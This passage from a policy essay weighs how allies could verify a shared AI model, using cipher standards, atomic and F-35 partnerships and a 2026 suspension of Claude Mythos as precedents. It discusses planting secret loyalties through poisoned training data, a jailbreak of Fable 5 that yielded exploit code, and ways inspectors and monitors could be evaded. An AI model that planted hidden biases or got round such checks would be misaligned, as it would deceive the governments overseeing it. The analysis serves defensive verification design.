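The NSA had considerable control over the process. Members of the ciphers' design team edited the proposed standard, so they decided how to respond to objections. In 2016 they told critics that the decision to start the project had already been made. Ashur and Luykx, who were among the opponents, add that a country more or less automatically approved unless it objected, and that many countries had nobody qualified to judge.

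But each country had one vote, and a draft needed the support of at least two thirds of those voting for or against. The first national ballot fell short at 65%, with 15 countries in favour, 8 against and 26 abstaining. The Americans dropped the smaller and weaker versions, and the second ballot passed by 15 to 7. The third failed by 14 to 8. In April 2018, at a meeting in Wuhan, the countries present voted on whether to continue. Eight chose to cancel, four chose to continue, and four abstained.

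The working group's reasons were that nobody had properly justified the designs and that experts did not understand their security well enough. It expressly made no judgement on whether the ciphers were secure. In *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (2018), Ashur and Luykx argue that it did not matter whether a backdoor existed, because approving the ciphers amid so much doubt would have harmed ISO's reputation.

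The rejection of the NSA's ciphers is the clearest example of allies turning down another ally's design without proof of tampering. A missing explanation and the designer's bad record were enough. A partner in a joint project could reject an AI model on the same grounds, without first finding the trigger or establishing intent.

Rejecting the NSA's ciphers was easy, though. ISO had already approved other ciphers for small devices, and the widely used Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) was good enough for most purposes, so nobody lost a service they relied on. Removing Huawei equipment was much harder for Britain. A ministry that refused the only frontier model available to its government might have to go back to a much weaker one, so partners are more likely to refuse a model if they have kept an alternative.

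The voting rules at ISO also helped, because they let eight small and medium-sized countries block the United States. Under the draft treaty for a joint AI project, by contrast, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and might be able to approve a model alone. Even at ISO, blocking the ciphers took three and a half years and persistent effort by a few specialists who travelled to meeting after meeting.

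The refusal was only partial, because a different committee has a standard for using Simon in radio-frequency identification tags, which ISO/IEC confirmed in April 2024. Members of a joint project might similarly find that another ministry was still using a model the inspectors had rejected, under a different approval.

Simon and Speck may well be secure. If so, the allies gave up two efficient ciphers, and the NSA lost a standard for ciphers it had designed honestly, because it could not or would not show its design work. When an agency rigs one design, others trust its next proposal less, which may also hurt colleagues who had no part in the rigging.

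### Five readings of a clock

The distrust also extended to numbers that the NSA had supplied in the 1990s. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures and other uses. One of them, P-256, is among the curves Dual EC uses. A formula generated each curve from one of these numbers, called a seed, which could be any number. The formula scrambles the seed, so a designer can't pick a weak curve and work backwards to its seed. But a designer who knew of a secret weakness could try an immense number of seeds until one produced a weak curve. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) treats the seeds as an example of the extra data a designer can publish to make a curve acceptable to the public, though it doesn't claim that anyone rigged these curves.

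The NSA had provided the seeds without explanation. Most specialists trusted them, since any weakness would have had to escape decades of outside research. But Dual EC gave people a reason to suspect the agency, as Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, and the NSA could not clear itself. Jerry Solinas, the employee who was said to have made the seeds, recalled scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" but could not remember the exact words. The colleague who wrote the code had forgotten them too, and nobody could find any archives. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year, Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered a reward for the missing phrases.

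Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported in October that the company's Claude model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, not to phrases. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure and got the same seeds. For P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 universal time on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd that the program tried.

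This makes a backdoor much less plausible because it shows how little choice the NSA had. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. The program accepted roughly twice as many seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others, so Valsorda generously assumes it could have picked any of the first 16 suitable candidates for each second. That gives about a billion (2^30) options. The best-known theory of how the NSA might have rigged the curves required 2^70, about a trillion times as many.

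A note of the five clock readings and the generator's name would have settled most of this in 2000. Instead, it took 26 years. The curves are now close to being phased out because standards bodies are replacing them with methods that can resist quantum computers.

An honest leading member of a joint AI project should therefore want good records for its own protection. Its model will probably pick up some national bias by accident, and sooner or later a partner will find it. A reliable training log lets the leading member show its partners which documents caused the bias. Otherwise it can only deny that the bias was deliberate, as a guilty government would, and its partners might then vote against later models that had nothing wrong with them.

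The records have to exist before anyone raises a suspicion, because a government could write a convincing log afterwards. A partner also could not count on someone reconstructing them later. Claude could recover the origin of the seeds because the generator always gives the same output for the same clock reading, and there was a limited number of readings to try. But nobody could work back in the same way from a finished model to the exact documents that trained it.

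Even a perfect log would be weaker evidence of a government's innocence than the clock readings were of the NSA's. A developer who selects 1,000 training documents from a pool of 2,000 can do so in nearly 2^2,000 ways, compared with 2^30 for the seeds. The log would show which documents the developer chose, but it would not prove that the developer chose them innocently. The leading member could limit its own freedom by agreeing on selection rules with its partners in advance and letting the partners draw random numbers to settle any choice the rules leave open.

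## Leaving and being shut out: the atomic bomb, the F-35 and Claude Mythos

The experts who voted down Simon and Speck gave up nothing they relied on. A partner in a joint AI project, by contrast, would have put in money, chips and staff, and its strongest sanction against a leading member that tampered would be to leave. That threat works only if the partner can manage without the project and the project would suffer without the partner. The leading member can also shut the partner out first. America's allies have experience of both.

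### The atomic partnership

In the summer of 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in planning an atomic bomb. A British committee had just concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and in October President Franklin Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill that the two countries coordinate their work or run it jointly. The British showed little enthusiasm. By July 1942 the Americans were overtaking them, and Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset" and urged a merger while Britain still had something to contribute. In January 1943 the Americans stopped sharing most of their findings. British officials looked into building a bomb alone and concluded that the country could not afford it during the war.

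Roosevelt and Churchill restored the partnership in the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, on these terms:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to a third country without the other's consent.
- The US president would decide what share of any post-war commercial benefits was fair to Britain.
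- A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would oversee the work and allocate scarce materials.

British and American scientists working on the same part of the atomic bomb project could exchange information freely, but the two countries would decide case by case what to share about the design and operation of the large plants. British scientists helped design the bomb at Los Alamos, but the Americans kept them out of the plutonium works at Hanford.

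Britain and the United States did follow this agreement's consent rule, which Davidson and colleagues cite as a model for shared decisions. Britain agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test. But Roosevelt and Churchill had made the agreement privately, and Congress did not know about it. In September 1944 they also initialled a written promise of full cooperation after the war. When Roosevelt died, American officials could not find their copy, which someone had filed among naval papers.

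In August 1946 President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred Americans from sharing most atomic information with any foreign country, including Britain. Senator Brien McMahon, the act's sponsor, later told Churchill that there would have been no act if McMahon had seen the Quebec Agreement.

Britain still had some leverage, because it was receiving about half the uranium from the Belgian Congo and the American programme needed more. In January 1948 the two governments agreed that the United States would get the Congo's whole output for 1948 and 1949, and that Britain would give up its right of consent over the use of the bomb. In return, the Americans agreed to share information on nine subjects, none of them weapon design. But Britain's bargaining position was weak, because it needed American economic aid and some senators wanted to make that aid depend on the uranium.

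Britain regained full cooperation only after showing that it could build nuclear weapons on its own. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led a British project that tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a powerful hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The Soviet launch of Sputnik had also made the US government more eager to pool Western science, but when Congress amended the act in July 1958, it allowed the government to share weapon designs only with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own. Only Britain met that condition, and the two countries signed a new agreement the day after the amendment.

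Britain took twelve years to regain nuclear cooperation with the United States. A country shut out of a joint AI project would probably not have that long to catch up, and would do better to have every member's legislature approve its rights before it contributes anything.

### The F-35 fighter

Nine countries paid to develop the F-35 fighter jet. The United States led, and Britain made the largest foreign contribution, about $2 billion. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, Britain's minister for defence procurement, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not buy the F-35 without the software and technical information it needed to operate and upgrade the jets independently. Britain could make this demand because it had not yet ordered the two aircraft carriers that the jets would fly from, and could still have built the ships for a different plane.

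In response to the threat, President George W. Bush and Tony Blair announced in May 2006 that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the jet, and so keep "operational sovereignty" over it. Drayson signed up to the next stage of the programme that December, saying that Britain had the assurances it needed.

The promise did not cover the source code. Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters in November 2009 that no partner would receive it. Several partners do have laboratory space at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Britain, Australia and Canada share one laboratory and Norway and Italy share another. Their staff prepare mission data there, the files the jet's sensors use to match radar signals to particular aircraft, ships or missile batteries. A partner can therefore decide what its jets recognise, but it can't read the program that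 uses the files, and it does the work on an American base. The equivalent in a joint AI project would be a right to fine-tune the model on the leading member's servers without seeing how the project had trained it.

Britain's alternative soon became more expensive. In 2010, with one carrier under construction and the other on order, the government decided to add catapults, which would also have let other types of jet use the ships. It dropped the plan in 2012, when the estimated cost of converting one ship had doubled to about £2 billion. Drayson had made his threat in 2006, when Britain was still free to choose. It would have been much less believable in 2012.

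Contributing to the F-35 programme as a partner did not protect Turkey from removal. It planned to buy 100 jets, and its companies made more than 900 of the parts. In July 2019 it accepted delivery of a Russian air defence system, which the United States feared would help Russia learn to detect the F-35. Five days after the first delivery, the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the programme. The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on moving the work elsewhere, while Turkey would lose about $9 billion in future business. Turkey objected that the decision was unilateral and contrary to the spirit of the alliance. It had paid about $1.4 billion, according to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, but none of its jets left the United States, and the US Air Force later bought eight aircraft built for Turkey.

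Turkey made useful parts for the F-35, but other companies could make them. A partner that supplies an AI project with translators, office space or 2% of the budget would be just as easy to replace.

In March 2025, after the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, European politicians and commentators asked whether it could also disable their F-35s remotely. The Pentagon office that runs the programme replied that there was no "kill switch". Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said the jet was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry also denied that anyone could block it remotely. These answers may well be correct, but partners that had never received the source code could not check them fully. Even without a kill switch, the United States could withhold spare parts and software updates, which would make the jets harder to keep flying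 and easier to shoot down.

### Claude Mythos

A government that uses an AI model over the internet holds no copy of it, so it has less protection than an air force with grounded jets. Claude Mythos is a company's product rather than a joint project, and no ally had a vote over it. But its suspension in June 2026 showed what happens when allied governments lose access to a leading model overnight.

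Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 50 organisations in April, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. At the beginning of June it announced access for roughly 150 more, in over 15 countries, if they met its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Accounts differ on whether the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had the model by then. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received access. But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* cites an ENISA official as saying the agency had no active access, and explains that the EU first had to arrange safeguards. ENISA had therefore probably been offered access but did not yet have it.

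On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a few trusted organisations got Mythos 5, which had fewer. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order covered cyber defenders working for America's partners.

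The reason came out gradually. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. The order's legal basis was partly the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Yet it applied to all foreigners in all countries, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. It adds that the Commerce Department had not previously treated remote use of software as an export. Allies could not study the order because the government had not published it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

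Allied governments complained but did not retaliate. On 14 June the European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)). The next day Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen called Europe "a trusted partner" and said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)). At the G7 summit in France, several delegations discussed access for "trusted partners", mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the opening dinner (Reuters, in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026)).

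Even Britain, the closest ally, got no exemption to keep using the models, although it had helped inspect them. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the country's AI Security Institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to test both models before release, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. A source close to President Trump had told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exception for Britain, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

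On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. The organisations the government approved were American. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious use. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

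Most allies did not get Mythos 5 back on 1 July, because the first organisations to regain access were all in the United States. ENISA began testing it only around September and did not have the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Britain's institute reportedly did not receive version 5.1 either. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites the Financial Times as reporting that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

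*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US agencies were meanwhile testing Mythos for espionage as well as defence. An ally without the model would have had trouble finding the flaws in its own networks that a government with the model could exploit.

An inspector would also want to know what happened during the suspension. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. The only change Anthropic described was a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report, and there is no evidence of any other change. But foreign users could not confirm this, because they used Fable as a remote service and had only Anthropic's account. If they had held the weights, they could have compared fingerprints from before and after the suspension.

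Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that Europeans drew the wrong conclusion. Reiners sees the order as a hasty reaction with the only tool available, and says a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without hurting America's most profitable companies. Reiners may be right about the motive, but it matters more to an ally deciding how far to depend on an American model that one department could cut it off in an evening, without asking Congress or any other government.

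### Who needs whom

Chipmaking equipment was the most valuable thing Europe could have withheld in June 2026. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. On 23 June, according to ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall*, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the AI supply chain. The suspension was then eleven days old. According to Reiners, the EU had received informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls on equipment such as ASML's. But it had not used that equipment as leverage, and its most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, did not get the guarantee he most wanted, of future access to American chips and models.

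Withholding ASML's machines would take effect slowly in any case. If the Netherlands left a joint AI project and stopped exporting them, the chips already in American data centres would keep running, and a three-month training run would finish before anyone noticed a shortage. Stopping maintenance and spare parts would hurt chip factories sooner. The United States could retaliate by withholding the machines' light sources, which come from San Diego. The threat is therefore more useful for winning inspection rights at the start, when a project is planning years of growth, than for stopping a tampered model that is nearly finished.

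Data centres could work faster. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that Europe should build them partly for leverage, since the leading companies are short of computing power. Anthropic, for example, had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent a competitor's chips. Under Forethought's draft treaty, half the project's computing power would be outside the United States. If the other eight founders held equal parts of that half, each would have 6.25% of the total. If one of them left, a 90-day training run would take 96 days, which the leading member could easily bear. If all eight left, it would take 180. Partners therefore gain a great deal by agreeing in advance to leave together. For the same reason, the leading member would have an incentive to offer one or two of them better terms to stay.

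Withdrawing researchers may be an ally's quickest form of leverage. The June order covered foreign engineers inside American laboratories, and AI Frontiers predicted on 19 June that the two sides would come to terms partly because those engineers were crucial to developing new models. A week later the government exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, well before it restored Mythos 5 to any foreign government. An allied government could not easily order its citizens home from California, but it could recall 50 of its own researchers in a day if it had seconded them to a joint project.

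A partner with nothing the project needs can still leave if it has an alternative. Europe had a partial one in June 2026, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available, and AI Frontiers judged it about as good as Fable 5 for most purposes. The Commission had access to a cybersecurity version of it, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). But a second American supplier does not protect an ally from the American government, which had also got OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Reiners points to Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek as a cheaper alternative, though a ministry that switched to one to escape an American bias might get a Chinese bias instead.

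Fear of losing customers can restrain a supplier even if none of them threatens to leave. According to Reiners, the Trump administration relaxed its controls on selling NVIDIA chips to China in 2025 because it feared handing the market to Huawei. Allies without an alternative supplier of their own have to ask for guarantees instead. Researchers at the University of Surrey advise mid-sized countries to negotiate these between governments rather than through commercial contracts. The guarantee Britain had on the atomic bomb in 1943 was of this kind, and it lasted three years.

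### What a leaving partner could keep

After 1946 Britain still had the people who had worked at Los Alamos, whereas Turkey left the F-35 programme without any of the jets. The difference suggests that, before joining an AI project, a partner should arrange for its staff to do real work on the training, so that they can build something similar later. It should also arrange to hold its share of the data and chips on its own soil.

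The weights would be the most valuable thing a departing member could take. Under Forethought's scheme of divided keys, it couldn't decrypt them without five others, so the treaty would have to promise it a usable copy. Running that copy would take far fewer chips than training the model did, though a small country might still have to rent them. The copy would also become outdated, because the project would have no reason to send updates to a country that had left.

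If a partner leaves because of tampering, the copy of the model it takes contains the loyalty too. It would be better off with a copy from before it thinks the tampering happened, and enough clean data to redo the rest of the training. The project would have to deposit checkpoints and training records with every partner as the work went along, because the leading member would be unlikely to hand them over after an accusation.

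Finally, a departing partner could take its findings with it. The BND left Crypto AG quietly, but a partner that published its evidence would help the others and might lead them to leave together. It might also reveal classified material and lose its place in other intelligence arrangements, so a treaty that gives members a right to leave should also set out what they may disclose when they do.

### Leaving late

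Leaving stops a partner from relying on the model in future, but the model's past work stays in the partner's files. Suppose a foreign ministry reads the model's daily summaries for three years, about 1,000 in all, before it discovers that they favour the leading member. By then, briefings, cables and negotiating positions have drawn on them. To find out what the model left out, someone would have to reread the original reports. If the ministry had relied on the summaries when it negotiated a gas treaty, their slant would not be grounds for reopening it.

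Any code the model had written for the ministry's own systems would be a worse problem, because it could contain weaknesses that only the leading member knew about. The leading member could still exploit them after the ministry had stopped using the model. The partner might also have trained smaller models on the shared model's answers. It would probably have to replace those too, since poisoned data can get past filters.

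The partner would also be less able to manage alone than before. The draft treaty restricts members' own large training runs, so the partner's engineers would be out of practice, and its civil servants might no longer write such summaries themselves. Britain gave itself seven years to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, even though other suppliers could sell it similar equipment.

These are reasons to decide early. AI Frontiers observes that American models are not yet deeply embedded in European public administration or critical infrastructure, which is one reason the June suspension did little lasting harm. Partners in a joint project could try to avoid becoming that dependent by switching the shared model off for one week a year and running their ministries on the fallback. If the week went badly, they would know their threat to leave was no longer believable, and the leading member would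 probably know it too.

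## What inspection costs in secrecy and speed

Anyone who inspects a shared model learns something about how to build one, and a rival may learn it from them. Inspection also takes time, during which the rival keeps working. The most detailed attempt to weigh these drawbacks is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It recommends that the United States and China, which trust each other much less than allies do, jointly delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. Each would need to check that the other was keeping the agreement, so *AI 2040* compares four arrangements for opening AI research to inspection.

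### Four arrangements

Under full openness, which the AI Futures Project prefers, almost everything an AI researcher can see would be public, including code, algorithms and experiments. Anyone could rent computing power inside the research data centres and run tests on half-trained models. The weights, a significant part of the training data and a few other sensitive items would stay inside, where no person could look at them directly.

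Under filtered reporting, researchers would work inside a guarded site alongside American and Chinese auditors. The researchers could still go home, but the outside world would get only reports that both governments had approved, possibly with parts blacked out. At a sealed site, researchers and auditors would have to stay, and only finished weights would leave, for the data centres that run the model. The last arrangement, a ban on large-scale AI research, would require inspectors to count chips but not to read code.

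The AI Futures Project estimated how much algorithmic knowledge (methods that get a better model out of the same chips and data) would leak under each arrangement. It calls the estimates very rough and says it has no security expertise.

The value of a leak depends on how fast algorithms improve. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., RAND, 2026), the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, algorithms become roughly three times as efficient each year. The last column of the table gives a rival's efficiency gain, assuming it discovers nothing itself and picks up the leaked share of one year's progress. Under full openness, for example, the rival's algorithms would become 3^0.67, or about 2.1, times as efficient.

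| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Estimated leak | Rival's gain in efficiency from one year's leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full openness | Anyone | 67% | 2.1 times |
| Filtered reports | Auditors on site, and readers of approved reports | 47% | 1.7 times |
| Sealed site | Auditors and researchers who cannot leave | 14% | 1.2 times |
| Ban on large-scale research | Nobody | None, as there are no new algorithms | None |

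The AI Futures Project expects most algorithms to leak through researchers who come and go, so filtering the reports would do little to prevent leaks. Leaks would fall much more if researchers were not allowed to leave.

### Would openness end secret loyalties?

The AI Futures Project argues that full openness would nearly eliminate the danger of a company or government planting secret loyalties in a model. American and Chinese monitors would track every training step of every leading model, and the record would be public. A developer that lied about a model's goals would leave evidence in the record. It might learn the habits of a few overstretched auditors, but it couldn't predict which analyses thousands of strangers would run on the logs. The one exception is that the two governments might collude to keep a secret from everyone else.

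Filtered reporting would depend on those few auditors. Suppose American companies trained the same political bias into their models. The American auditors might be too busy to notice it, or might not care because their own government had the same bias. The Chinese auditors might also be too busy, or might not be interested in a bias that mattered only in American politics.

Openness is less of a safeguard than claimed when a model's loyalties come from its training data. A significant part of that data would stay hidden, so outsiders could read the training code but not all the documents the model learned from. Automated screening could cover the hidden part, but Draganov and colleagues got poisoned data past every screen they tried. Open logs would expose an undeclared training run much more reliably than they would expose a few thousand slanted examples.

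### What changes among allies

Allied inspectors would have a better reason to look for tampering than Chinese auditors, whose own ministries would presumably not depend on the American models. But allies might be slower to report what they found. China would probably enjoy embarrassing the United States, while an ally might keep quiet in return for a favour, as several intelligence services did about Crypto AG.

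The plan can also tolerate leaks that a joint project could not. China would be a party to the agreement, and both countries would limit work on new algorithms, so there would be fewer secrets to lose. Leaks from a group of allies racing against China would give its methods to the competitor it most wanted to beat. Its realistic choices are therefore filtered reports and a sealed site.

Filtered reports would work better among allies than between rivals, because all the member governments could read the full version confidentially. Four of the founding countries in Forethought's draft treaty are outside the Five Eyes and might need new security agreements before they could read it.

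If the site were sealed, partners would have to rely almost entirely on the few auditors they sent in. The AI Futures Project describes this as handing trust to the auditors, because too little information would get out for anyone else to supervise the work. A Japanese minister, for example, might know only that three Japanese auditors had been in a compound in Texas for a year and had not complained. Partners would need at least one exception to the secrecy, an alarm that their auditors could raise without the leading member's permission.

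### Weights leave slowly, ideas quickly

Under full openness, the plan would limit what the research data centres release to the public to about one megabyte per second. At that rate, smuggling out a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, or two terabytes in total, would take about 23 days. A separate, much faster channel would carry finished weights to the data centres that run the model, and it would need its own protection.

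A thief who used the whole allowance for three weeks would be easy to spot. Hiding the weights in a twentieth of the ordinary traffic would take about 463 days, and the model would be badly out of date by then. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut this to 116 days but reduce the model's quality somewhat.

The limit does almost nothing to protect algorithms. A ten-page description of a new training method might contain 30,000 bytes, which would take three hundredths of a second to send out. Somebody could also simply remember the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most important ideas in AI, including the attention mechanism behind today's language models, are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

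Under the same limit, a training set of 15 trillion word fragments, at four bytes each, would take nearly two years to send home, so partners would have to read it on site. They might also have to do without their own copy of the weights for private testing, since a thief who stole it could learn some of the methods that produced the model. A partner could instead keep its own locked machine inside the project's data centre and test the model there.

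### Checks that reveal less

At Resende, Brazil's screens hid the centrifuges while inspectors measured the uranium going in and out. Software might allow something similar for AI. The two sides would agree on a program that each can read line by line, and it would examine the leading member's data and output only the answer they have agreed to share. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) contrasts such a program, which can be written to retain nothing, with human inspectors, since nobody can prove that they have forgotten what they saw.

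If one side owns the machine, the other needs some assurance about what is running on it. Secure chips provide this by decrypting data only inside a sealed area. The chip takes and signs a fingerprint of the program in that area. Each side releases the key to its data only if the fingerprint matches that of the program it approved.

Evaluators can already put secret questions to a secret model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test in which the evaluation group AVERI, and then Singapore's AI safety institute, questioned Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on secure chips. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google never saw the questions or answers. Partners in a joint project would value the hidden questions most, because the leading member's engineers could not train the next version to pass the same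 test.

Harack thinks developers and institutes could already use the approach on a large scale, but bases this on an earlier, weaker trial. In that trial, in 2024, OpenMined, Britain's AI institute and staff from Anthropic used only public material. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes it as a small-scale test in which an open model stood in for Anthropic's own. The Gemini test is better evidence, though it used Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

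The Gemini test also ran in Google's own cloud. Partners' tests would probably run in data centres under the leading member's control, on chips designed by an American company. Harack considers secure chips good enough for most commercial work but warns against relying on them if the United States or China tried hard to break them. The United States, which allies would have most reason to suspect, is therefore one of the two governments best able to defeat the check.

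*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre for more sensitive material. The leading member's machines would fingerprint their data and calculations as they worked. The leading member would then bring the data to the centre, which both sides would guard, and matching fingerprints would confirm that it was the original. The partners could run their own secret tests on it, and only the results would leave. They would need to choose the host country carefully, because Switzerland, the obvious neutral choice, kept quiet about Crypto AG.

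Suppose the agreed program reads every training document about disputes between members and reports, yes or no, whether they favour the United States by more than an agreed margin. A thousand answers contain at most 125 bytes, about as much as one long sentence, so they could hardly reveal a training method. But a Dutch minister who received a "yes" would have no evidence to show the other members or the Americans. The treaty would therefore need a second stage in which human inspectors read the suspicious documents on site.

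A narrow check also finds only what its designers thought to look for. METR, which evaluates AI models, has had this problem when questioning companies. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR staff member, reports that evaluators had to link each question to a specific risk in advance and could not ask for a detailed description of how a company trained its models. The staff member's friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without having the blueprints.

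Deeper access doesn't guarantee a fuller report. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on removed material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. With a report like that, a partner government could not easily persuade a sceptical ally to suspend a model.

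Inspectors who stay on site are still the method that partners could use soonest. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of development, but that physical access could often replace them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six approaches. Whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work need little new technology. The other three are security features built into chips, taps on cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters. These could provide stronger evidence, but a determined state could probably evade them until engineers solve a long list of problems. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is one attempt to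 combine such devices into a system for existing data centres. It is a working draft, published with a request for readers to find its mistakes.

These methods are also designed for larger projects. Baker and colleagues cover work that uses thousands of chips for months and deliberately exclude smaller activities. A government could plant a loyalty in the shared model with far less computing power, so its partners would have to extend the checks to every fine-tuning job on that model.

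### The case for a closed national project

Some American analysts want the United States to build the most advanced AI in a closed project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes how hard such a project would be to protect even without foreign partners. The AI companies' security is far too weak to stop a determined foreign state, parts made abroad could contain Chinese implants, and Chinese intelligence can pressure researchers through their families and finances. Eight more governments would bring their own officials, contractors and buildings, and each of these would be another route for theft.

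Suppose China has a 30% chance of stealing the project's secrets from American sites in a given year, and an independent 5% chance of stealing them from each of eight partners. The overall risk would rise from 30% to 54%. If the partners held no secrets at home and only sent inspectors to the American sites, and each delegation added a 1% risk, the total would be about 35%. On these invented numbers, inspection adds much less risk of theft than spreading the project over nine countries.

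Inspectors would be unusually valuable to a spy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting algorithms, which means that as few people as possible should know the whole. But an inspector looking for a loyalty that could have entered the model at any stage of training needs to see every stage, so a partner's chief inspector might understand more of the project than most of its engineers.

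Both sides of the argument can cite the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, came to Los Alamos with the British team, so a partner was a route for theft. But Theodore Hall, who also passed on bomb secrets, was an American recruited by the project itself. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* points out that the project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and predicts that China would also find out about a secret American AI project. That weakens the case for hiding a project's existence and what its models can do. It is a weaker argument for sharing the weights or the training methods, which would help a rival much more.

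Closing a project would also slow it down. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers originally came from China, so strict vetting could exclude many of the researchers most useful to the project. Even a standard government background check can take months or years. Sella Nevo, a security researcher interviewed for the article, replied that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly on the most advanced models. A joint project could likewise clear only a few inspectors to examine the weights and have the rest read training data.

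Even the METR employee who supports full openness accepts that it would expose valuable company secrets and give up a large part of America's lead over China, and expects governments to settle for some form of outside auditing instead.

### What a month costs

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate the effect of delay. METR measures the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length now doubles about every 3.6 months, so a one-month hold would put a project behind by a factor of 2^(1/3.6), or about 1.2. The best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. A project that paused at that level for a month would face rivals whose models could handle tasks of about 33 hours.

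How far inspections set a project back depends largely on whether its engineers keep working during them. If they train the next model while partners inspect the last one, each release comes out a month late, but the project never falls more than a month behind. If all work stops for every inspection, the delays add up. A project that alternated three months of work with a one-month stop would fall three months further behind each year. Its rivals' models would handle tasks 1.8 times as long as its own can after one year, and 3.2 times as long after two.

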